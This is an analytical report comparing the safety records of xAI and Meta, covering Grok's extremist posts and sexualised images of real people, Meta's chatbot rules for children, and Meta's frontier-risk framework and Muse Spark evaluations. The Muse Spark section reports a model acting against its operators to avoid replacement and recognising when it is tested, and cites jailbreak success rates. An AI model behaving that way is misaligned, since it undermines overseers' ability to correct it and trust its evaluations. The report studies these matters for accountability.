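Grok's answers depend partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI attaches to every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

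On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Within days, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the new line and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

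The company apologised on 12 July and said in a published explanation that an update to the software around the model had left outdated code running for 16 hours. The code included instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it replied to extremist posts in extremist language. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

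On this account, nobody intended the posts and the underlying model did not cause them. But someone at xAI had written the instructions, no test caught their effect before release, and the update stayed live for 16 hours despite the monitoring xAI had promised in May. The instructions also resembled Musk's earlier changes at X. He had loosened the platform's rules in the name of free speech, and his lab then instructed Grok to put less weight on avoiding offence.

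### Sexualised images of real people

Grok's image and video generator, Imagine, had a "spicy" mode for sexual content. Musk defended the mode in August 2025 by posting that similar material had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, had already asked enforcement authorities to act when Imagine was a standalone app with some obstacles to using real photographs. In December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images.

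Virginia's lawyers also quote the instructions that xAI had published for Grok. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

People inside both companies reportedly saw the danger. In November The Information reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. It also reported that staff at X feared Grok's image tool would spread illegal pictures. An unnamed source told CNN that staff had repeatedly raised concerns with Musk about Grok's content. A second unnamed source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine.

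Around the time of that meeting, three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training and on reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Their reasons are not public. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. The Post and CNN may not have counted the same people, but three departures would be a serious loss to a team of about that size.

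In late December, users discovered they could tag Grok under someone else's photograph and ask it to change the person's clothes. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thinks the trend may have begun with adult performers promoting themselves. Other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not consented. Musk reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

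AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 randomly chosen Grok images and 50,000 requests from 25 December to 1 January. Of the images that showed people, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of images, or roughly 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds and images with nothing sexual in them, so it is not a count of abuse images. But AI Forensics found that Grok had complied when users asked for minors in erotic positions.

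The Center for Countering Digital Hate made the most widely repeated estimate. X had sued the centre over earlier research and lost in the trial court. The centre's researchers found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in a random sample of 20,000, and scaled that up to the 4.6 million or so images that Grok produced on X in 11 days:

101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a firmer claim than the method supports. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging a person's age in an altered picture adds more doubt. The centre estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images of adults and children in total. The New York Times gave a lower estimate, that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

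Grok was producing some 420,000 images a day on X, far too many for people to check after they appeared, so a safeguard would have been most useful inside Grok, before it posted anything. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, told CNN that a developer can scan an image for a child and make the model behave more cautiously. Doing so slows the product, takes more computing power and blocks some harmless requests. If he is right, xAI could have prevented much of the harm by accepting the drawbacks that other companies were already accepting.

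Other companies' safeguards had gaps. CNN noted that researchers had found AI-generated videos of apparent minors in sexualised clothing on TikTok and OpenAI's Sora app. But Virginia argues that most major developers had designed their products to refuse sexualised images, partly to prevent this kind of abuse, and that xAI declined to do so.

### How the company responded

On 1 January 2026 an xAI employee replied to a user's complaint by saying that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Two days later Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account added that the company removes such material, suspends accounts and works with the police.

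Suspending the user is how a platform deals with someone who posts an illegal picture. It suited Grok badly because the company's own software had made and published the picture, and the tool could still produce more after the user was suspended. Musk and his staff had applied a habit from content moderation to a product that needed a different approach, which is a more specific carry-over than a general indifference to harm.

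xAI next restricted image generation to paying users. According to Virginia's lawsuit, this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January X announced safeguards that also covered paying users, but two days later people could still produce such images, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). Virginia alleges that Grok's separate app and website went on making them as well. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok.

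The company gives a different account in a statement that Rankin quotes. It calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Its rules had long banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

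"Promptly" is hard to reconcile with the two weeks between the employee's reply and the wider safeguards, or with the images people made afterwards. Users also needed no special skill to misuse the tool, since many simply asked for a bikini. But there is no public evidence that Musk wanted Grok to make sexual images of children. He reportedly complained that xAI was "over-censoring" Grok in general, and he has long argued publicly against censorship and "woke" AI.

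SpaceX warned investors that Grok's looser modes, which it described as deliberately less reserved, could produce exploitative or nonconsensual images, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). It had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. When it filed, SpaceX knew that the modes' design carried this risk, and it was still offering them.

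Half of xAI's 12 founders, including Ba, had left by February 2026, and accounts differ on why people left. Musk said some departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", and wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", as quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Two unnamed former employees told The Verge that safety was the problem. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The first claim is exaggerated, since xAI had at least a few safety staff and some tests, but the second is consistent with what Musk says in public.

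### Where the official cases stand

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X in January 2026 and could fine it up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. By then it had received X's first quarterly report on hate and terror content, which showed faster reviews. Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

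The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of all three of its reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. The omission matches what CNN's sources said about X's safety team. X did not treat Grok as its responsibility, and xAI had very few people who could have taken it on.

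In the United States, California ordered xAI on 16 January to stop and gave it five days to report what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Attorneys general from many other states jointly asked xAI in a letter how it would stop Grok making the images and remove existing ones (Michigan Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and New Mexico filed an 83-page complaint on 1 December (Willis, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, 2026).

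New Mexico is suing Musk personally as well as his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from employees, testers and users. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) describes these as "years of warnings", but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement gives no dates for them. Warnings from before December 2025 would show that xAI launched the tool knowing the danger, while later ones would show only that it was slow to react.

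None of these lawsuits has yet established any facts. Rankin also notes that Virginia and Oregon relied heavily on investigative journalism, so their complaints do not independently confirm the press reports they agree with.

### Catastrophic risks

Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could endanger humanity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His warnings and support for a pause gave some reason to expect xAI to take more care with model risk than X took with content moderation.

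xAI did publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for the final version, and published that in August. The August version covered help with weapons and loss of control, and it set numerical limits for release. A model was to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests that xAI tested. It was also to lie in fewer than half of the trials on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise hold to be true. The second limit is a lenient one.

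xAI's record on system cards is uneven. It released Grok 4 without one on 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a card six weeks later. It published the card for Grok 4.1 on the day the model was released in November. Outsiders can still learn what the lab found from a late card, but they cannot use it to object before the public has the model.

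The most important criticism comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. They gave xAI a failing grade and found that it had no procedure for deciding on release when a model crossed a threshold. Such a procedure would specify who checks the results, who can stop a launch and what has to change before it goes ahead. Without one, Musk could release a model that had failed every test in the framework without breaking any company rule. The experts also found no data on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research themselves, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

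Some of this may reflect secrecy, since xAI was not among the five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire and may have staff and procedures it has not disclosed. xAI is worse than the leading labs on these measures, but the experts considered none of those labs' frameworks adequate. The institute found that several of xAI's rivals lacked clear decision-making authority in their frameworks, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

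Having a framework is weak evidence of Musk's intentions, because the law increasingly requires one. MLex (2026) reported that SpaceX told investors xAI faced regulatory risk from the EU's AI Act and from frontier AI laws in California and New York. xAI may also have improved since the experts finished. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that SpaceX released a new model in September 2026.

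One lawsuit involves both everyday and catastrophic harms. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors and lost his job in September 2025, before a planned presentation to xAI's leaders about safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). In his complaint, he describes fears that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information useful for weapons of mass destruction, according to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when that report was published.

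Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), so he knows the subject but also has a professional interest in it. His account is one side of an employment dispute. If a court accepts it, it would show that the same managers dismissed warnings about both hateful posts and weapons. Evidence of this kind is needed to show that a firm's trust and safety record carries over to how it handles catastrophic risk, and it is mostly missing.

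### What Twitter's record could have predicted

Suppose someone in early 2023, before Musk announced xAI, had used only public information about Twitter to forecast how he would run an AI lab.

| Twitter by early 2023 | Natural forecast for a lab | What happened at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Musk dismissed nearly all of the AI ethics team | Few safety staff | Reportedly two or three for most of 2025 |
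| He restored banned accounts and attacked censorship | Looser limits than rivals | "Spicy" mode, and prompts that welcomed political incorrectness |
| He broke a promise to wait for a moderation council | Safety promises slip | A late framework, and image safeguards that did not fully work |
| He called removing child exploitation the top priority | Strictness about sexual images of children | Grok produced them |

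The first three forecasts, which rely on Musk's actions, hold up well. The fourth fails because it relies on his statements. A careful observer might have noticed at the time that his statements were less reliable, since Musk had already broken his promise about the council.

The table relies on hindsight, however. An observer in 2023 could instead have predicted a cautious lab from Musk's long record of warnings about AI. Nothing at Twitter indicated how xAI would test whether its models could help users develop biological weapons.

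The image scandal is also a poor test of whether X's trust and safety record predicts how xAI handles model risk. By December 2025, X and xAI were one company and Grok was publishing the images on X, so the scandal was partly another failure of X's trust and safety. The choices xAI made alone are better evidence: its prompts, the size of its safety team, the delay to its framework, and the separate app that Virginia says kept producing images after X announced its safeguards.

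The company's youth could explain several of those choices. xAI was less than three years old when the image scandal broke, and a new lab tends to hire people to build models before people to test them. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has a sister social network. This is evidence against blaming X's habits for xAI's poor handling of catastrophic risks. xAI also took no longer than Anthropic to publish its first framework. Anthropic took about two and a half years, though it had no earlier frameworks to copy.

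xAI's youth is a less convincing explanation for the everyday harms. A young company may struggle to find safety staff, but xAI already had experienced people and lost them. It also advertised a mode for sexual content, which inexperience does not explain.

Competition helps to explain that. xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and former employees complained that it was "stuck in the catch-up phase". Nolan cites a Financial Times report that its AI companions had attracted less use than Musk wanted. A lab that is behind its rivals can gain users by offering what they refuse to. Virginia similarly alleges that the company stripped out safeguards to push a "lagging product". But other labs were behind too, and they mostly competed in other ways. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told CNN that the scandal made xAI look more like a deepfake nude site than like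 OpenAI or Meta.

Musk's views best explain why xAI loosened these particular restrictions. He had done much the same at Twitter, he defended the spicy mode in public, and unnamed sources describe him objecting to limits on Imagine. It was easier for him to get his way because xAI was a young, small lab rushing to compete, and few people there were in a position to refuse him. His ownership explains much less about how xAI handled catastrophic risks, because young labs with no connection to Musk or to any social network did just as badly.

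## Meta's AI lab: chatbot rules, a dissolved team and later model testing

Meta has done AI research for more than a decade, so unlike xAI, it cannot blame inexperience for its mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company and makes the final decisions about both its platforms and its AI. Yet Meta's handling of AI risk has been inconsistent. Its written rules once allowed chatbots to flirt with children, which is roughly what critics of Facebook and Instagram would have expected. But its testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks became far more thorough in 2026, a year after it loosened its content moderation.

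### Two teams that Meta broke up

Meta's Responsible Innovation group advised product teams on the harm that new features might do. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and specialists in ethics and civil rights. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the group. A spokesman said that its work would pass to teams dealing with specific issues and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them jobs.

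The second group, Responsible AI, was Meta's AI ethics team. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Facebook's leaders had steered it towards making algorithms fair to different groups of users and away from misinformation and polarisation, where fixes might have slowed the platform's growth. Layoffs had shrunk the team by late 2023, and Business Insider reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up the team. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to core product development and would keep investing in safe AI.

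There is a reasonable case for the move. Good advice from a central team that has to ask permission can be ignored, and someone who sits with the engineers hears about a feature while it is still easy to change. But the move also put these people under managers whose main job was to ship products, and an organisation chart does not show whether an adviser in that position can stop a launch.

### Chatbots and children

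In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's body, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed a chatbot to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false information as long as it added a disclaimer.

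Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. One author's mistake is a poor explanation for them, since several departments had approved the rules.

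In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta emails and messages that New Mexico had filed in court in a lawsuit over children's safety. In early 2024, child-safety staff had objected to plans for romantic chatbots involving under-18s. One employee wrote that March that they had pushed hard to let parents switch the chatbots off, but managers in the generative AI group had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. Stone replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

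If the messages are accurate, Meta still had specialists in 2024 who saw the danger and raised it early, but Zuckerberg overruled them. Two people also told Reuters that he had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Breaking up the ethics team may therefore have mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because he would probably have overruled that team too.

Meta changed its approach under pressure. Two weeks after the Reuters story, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In October 2025 it announced parental controls much like those its staff had reportedly asked for in 2024. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its chatbot characters until it had built a new version.

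Regulators have asked questions about Meta's chatbots, but the big penalties against the company concern its platforms. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. A Future of Life Institute reviewer cited this verdict and the sexual chatbot incidents as parts of one record.

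The largest case ended in August 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* that Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., and stop showing them "likes" on their posts. The deal came days into the trial, before Zuckerberg testified, so the court never ruled on the accusations.

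Meta's record was a good guide to the product harms of its chatbots. The Wall Street Journal had published leaked research on Instagram and teenagers in 2021, and 29 states sued Meta in the autumn of 2023, just as it was launching its first chatbot characters. An observer could reasonably have predicted then that Meta would prioritize young people's use of a chatbot over warnings from its own safety staff.

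### Automating the risk reviews

Before Meta launches a new feature, it reviews the harm the feature could do to users' privacy, to children and to public debate. Most changes used to need approval from human reviewers. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team would then check for itself that it had met them.

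Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. But the documents NPR saw suggested that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, told NPR that product managers and engineers are not experts in these risks and that Meta judges them on how quickly they launch products. In October 2025 Meta told employees in its risk division that it was cutting jobs there as automation took over more of the work.

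Automation could improve the routine reviews. A tired reviewer who approves hundreds of small changes a week will miss things, and software at least applies the same questions each time. The danger is in deciding which launches count as low-risk, because a team in a hurry has an incentive to describe its product as routine.

This matters for advanced models as well as for Instagram features. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the safety framework it adopted in April 2026, cites the company's mandatory review of new launches as one of the checks on its models. It does not specify how much of that review people still do.

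### From the first safety framework to the second

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, a month after the moderation changes. It had promised one at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The April 2026 version adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

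Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as low-skilled people obtaining a known biological weapon. It then describes scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and tests whether a model has the abilities each scenario requires. Its framework covers a danger only if it meets four conditions: Meta can simulate a plausible route to it, the harm would be catastrophic, people could not already cause that harm without general-purpose AI, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to repair.

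These conditions exclude slow-moving harms, which Meta leaves to its other safety processes. They also exclude everything in the chatbot scandal, so a company could follow this framework fully and still let its chatbots seduce teenagers.

Meta rates each model before it adds safeguards, and the rating determines what it may do next.

| Rating before safeguards | Meaning in the 2026 version | What Meta does, 2025 version | What Meta does, 2026 version |
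|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent it | Stops development if it cannot reduce the risk | Develops "with mitigations", and only if the risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Does not release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Releases only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
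| Moderate or lower | Release could not substantially contribute | Releases | Releases |

The middle row barely changed, but the top row is now weaker. In 2025, the framework required Meta to stop if it could not make a critical model safe. Now Meta may continue if it judges the risk acceptable, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted this as backsliding on a commitment to pause. The new version is broader and more detailed than the old one, but it loosens the requirement to stop, which would be the hardest one for Meta to follow.

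### What the tests measure

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with a cheap screening test of simple hacking puzzles. A model gets ten attempts at each, and if it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops there. The screen is deliberately sensitive. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would reach the limit:

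1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 75%

A model that reaches the limit in any category is provisionally rated high-risk, and Meta may not release it until harder tests are complete. For a definite "high" rating, a model must do something like break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produce a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

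For chemical and biological weapons, the testers ask the model about relevant science, have it diagnose failed laboratory procedures, and let it operate biological design software. They also test a version that Meta has not trained to refuse, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The framework sets no numerical limit for capability here, but it gives an example of how good the safeguards must be. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when someone uses typical tricks to get round its safeguards.

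That is a low standard, because a model could give unsafe answers to three in five questions under attack and still pass. Meta says it may raise the figures for more capable models, and its models have so far done much better on the first of them. But Meta could still release a considerably worse model without breaking its rules.

The tests for loss of control measure a model's ability to do AI research on its own, to tell a test from real use, and to pursue a hidden goal without a monitoring system noticing. These abilities would undermine the other tests.

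### The release of Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model under the new framework, on 8 April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the full results in more than 150 pages. Before safeguards, the model met the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same ratings to a version that reasons for longer.

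Its successor followed in July. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta again rated the unprotected model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons and said it could not rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in both areas, and released the model the same day, both in its own apps and to outside developers.

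Meta rates a model "high risk" based on what it could do without safeguards. Its framework prescribes releasing such a model with safeguards, and the 2025 version would have allowed this too. The decision was sound if the safeguards work. They include training the model to refuse, detecting people who keep trying, and monitoring users' activity over long periods for signs of a weapons project. Meta keeps some of the details secret so that attackers cannot use them.

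The published figures are encouraging. Muse Spark 1.1 refused or safely answered 97.7% of the BioTIER questions, compared with 94.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 69.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a standard test of tricks for getting forbidden answers, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1, down from 25.2% against the first Muse Spark.

Meta's caution about cyberattacks also seems genuine. The new model solved 92.9% of the puzzles in Cybench, a common hacking benchmark, up from 65.4%. On two harder tests it scored less than 1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 15% and 26%. Meta could have cited those low scores to avoid the "high" label, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

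In April, Meta tested Muse Spark and models that anyone can download on the obstacles that people making weapons usually run into. Muse Spark scored 50% on the obstacles to a biological attack, and the best downloadable model scored 56%. If the scores reflect how much each model would help in practice, the release added little to the danger of a biological attack, because a would-be attacker had little to gain from getting around Meta's safeguards. But two models can score alike on a set of questions and differ greatly in how useful they are in a real laboratory.

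### Who checks the results

Meta chooses the tests, runs most of them, sets the rating, builds the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. The chief AI officer, assisted by a director of alignment and risk, oversees the process and approves releases. The board oversees compliance in general, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the framework gives the board no power over whether to release a model. Meta also had no way to audit the framework, and the reviewers recommended that it set one up.

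The reviewers also criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds. The criticism is fair for chemical and biological capability, which they considered a serious gap, but too broad overall, since the cyber screen has a published threshold.

Critics have questioned Meta's reported test results before. In April 2025 they accused the company of training an earlier model on the test questions, which a Meta executive denied, according to Fortune (2026). The new framework partly addresses this concern by keeping certain safety tests hidden from the teams that train the models.

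People outside Meta do some of the testing. Biosecurity specialists advised on the biological tests. An external team found a handful of ways past the first Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta closed most of them before launch. Meta also used PropensityBench, a test of how models behave in realistic high-stakes situations, developed by academics and the data company Scale AI (University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*).

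Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta followed up and found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

A model that can spot a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, which makes later improvements hard to interpret. In one simulation of office work, the first Muse Spark acted against its operators' interests, for instance to avoid replacement, in 47.7% of trials, while Muse Spark 1.1 did so in 1.1%. Meta may have fixed the problem, or the new model may have become better at recognising a well-known test, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Meta acknowledged a general form of this difficulty in April,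 when it wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests could not rule this out.

Outsiders therefore depend on Meta's employees to speak up if the published account is wrong, and the company has a poor record on whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and by "other suppression of dissent". In March 2025, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir. That September, former researchers told a Senate panel that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

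When Meta published the new framework, it was still developing a procedure for employees to report breaches. Employees would be able to report anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and their reports would go to the company's internal governance staff, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer would therefore receive any complaint about his or her own decision to release a dangerous model. Meta's treatment of critics is the part of its platform record most likely to matter for catastrophic risks, because employees would probably be the first to know that a test had gone wrong.

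### Why testing improved while moderation loosened

New people who had built safety tests elsewhere account for part of it. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. He brought colleagues with him and hired others from rival labs. Summer Yue, the contact for the first Muse Spark report, had led safety research at Scale AI. Nathaniel Li, the contact for the second, was the lead author of WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge that both reports use.

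They also had a fresh start. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's October announcement of a newer model, describes a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI work that began 14 months earlier. A lab that is already rewriting its software and procedures can add testing more easily than one that has to keep products running. Meta's rebuilt lab published a long safety report in its first year, which weakens the excuse that xAI was too young to test properly. However, Meta had far more money than xAI and years of earlier research.

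According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company turned trust and safety guidelines from its platforms into principles for training Muse Spark, and taught the model the reasons behind them. It had previously trained models to handle risky situations one by one. This carry-over is useful because moderators' experience of difficult cases helps a lab write better rules. However, it mostly concerns product harms such as bullying, and even decades of experience with those offer little help with risks such as nerve agents.

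Regulation probably explains why Meta published so much. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish detailed safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it strengthens whistleblower protections (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*). The law took effect in January 2026, three months before Meta's new framework. Meta's planned reporting procedure covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, almost word for word the language of the law.

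But SB 53 does not require tests as extensive as Meta's. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. The law also cannot explain why Meta did more than xAI, which faces the same requirements. Meta published its first framework months before SB 53 became law.

The models' greater ability explains much of the rest. Under the framework, a model that codes well enough gets cyber tests, and one that does well on the simple tests gets harder ones. Outside developers could also connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, which created more ways for things to go wrong and more for Meta to examine. A lab with less capable models would need fewer tests even if it were just as careful.

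None of this explains why Zuckerberg, who reportedly overruled his child-safety staff in 2024, let the new safety staff do their work. The most likely reason is that he had little to lose. Hardly anyone stops using Meta AI because it won't explain how to culture a pathogen, but many people might use a companion chatbot less if it refused to flirt. Loosening moderation was also popular with the new administration in Washington, while nobody was campaigning for easier access to bioweapons. On this view, Meta's priorities stayed the same throughout, and it became strict where that was unlikely to lose it users or political support.

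If so, Meta's good testing is weaker evidence of future caution than it seems. Meta will give up more by being cautious if customers want a dangerous ability. Cybersecurity is the obvious candidate, because software that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

### Better documents and better decisions

Meta's test results may all be accurate and still not influence what the company does. Its chatbot standards are a reason for doubt. They were also long and detailed, and the right departments had approved them, but they contained poor judgement that these procedures had not corrected.

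Meta published the Muse Spark reports, whereas outsiders learned of the chatbot standards only through a leak. The reports include results that embarrass the company, such as the 47.7% in the office simulation and the finding that the first Muse Spark was easier to manipulate through a long conversation than the OpenAI and Anthropic models Meta compared it with. Meta improved on several of these weaknesses within three months. Publication gives critics results to check and gives safety staff a public baseline that later models must not fall below.

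Meta has not always published its reports on a model when it released the model. The reports for the first Muse Spark appear to have come out 20 days after its launch, while the one for Muse Spark 1.1 has the same date as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, with a model card that covered the main catastrophic risks. Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", according to Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). As before, Meta could not rule out "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

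Every one of these assessments ended in a release. The safeguards may be good, or Meta may have been willing to call them good enough whatever the tests showed. To tell which, an outsider would need to see a case in which Meta postponed a planned launch because of safety tests. The closest example is a minor one. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it held back the most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). It expected the delay to be short.

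## Ethics and safety teams dissolved at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Other companies besides Meta have broken up teams that looked for harm in their AI. Google got rid of the two leaders of its AI ethics team in 2020 and 2021, Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams in 2023, and OpenAI has disbanded three groups concerned with the long-term effects of AI since 2024. Departing staff often talk to reporters, so closures like these are among the few things outsiders learn about what happens inside a lab. They are most informative when the team had real influence and nobody took over its work.

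OpenAI is a useful comparison because it began as a research lab with no platform to moderate, so experience running a social network cannot explain what happened to its safety teams.

### Google: two dismissals, and a lab with other origins

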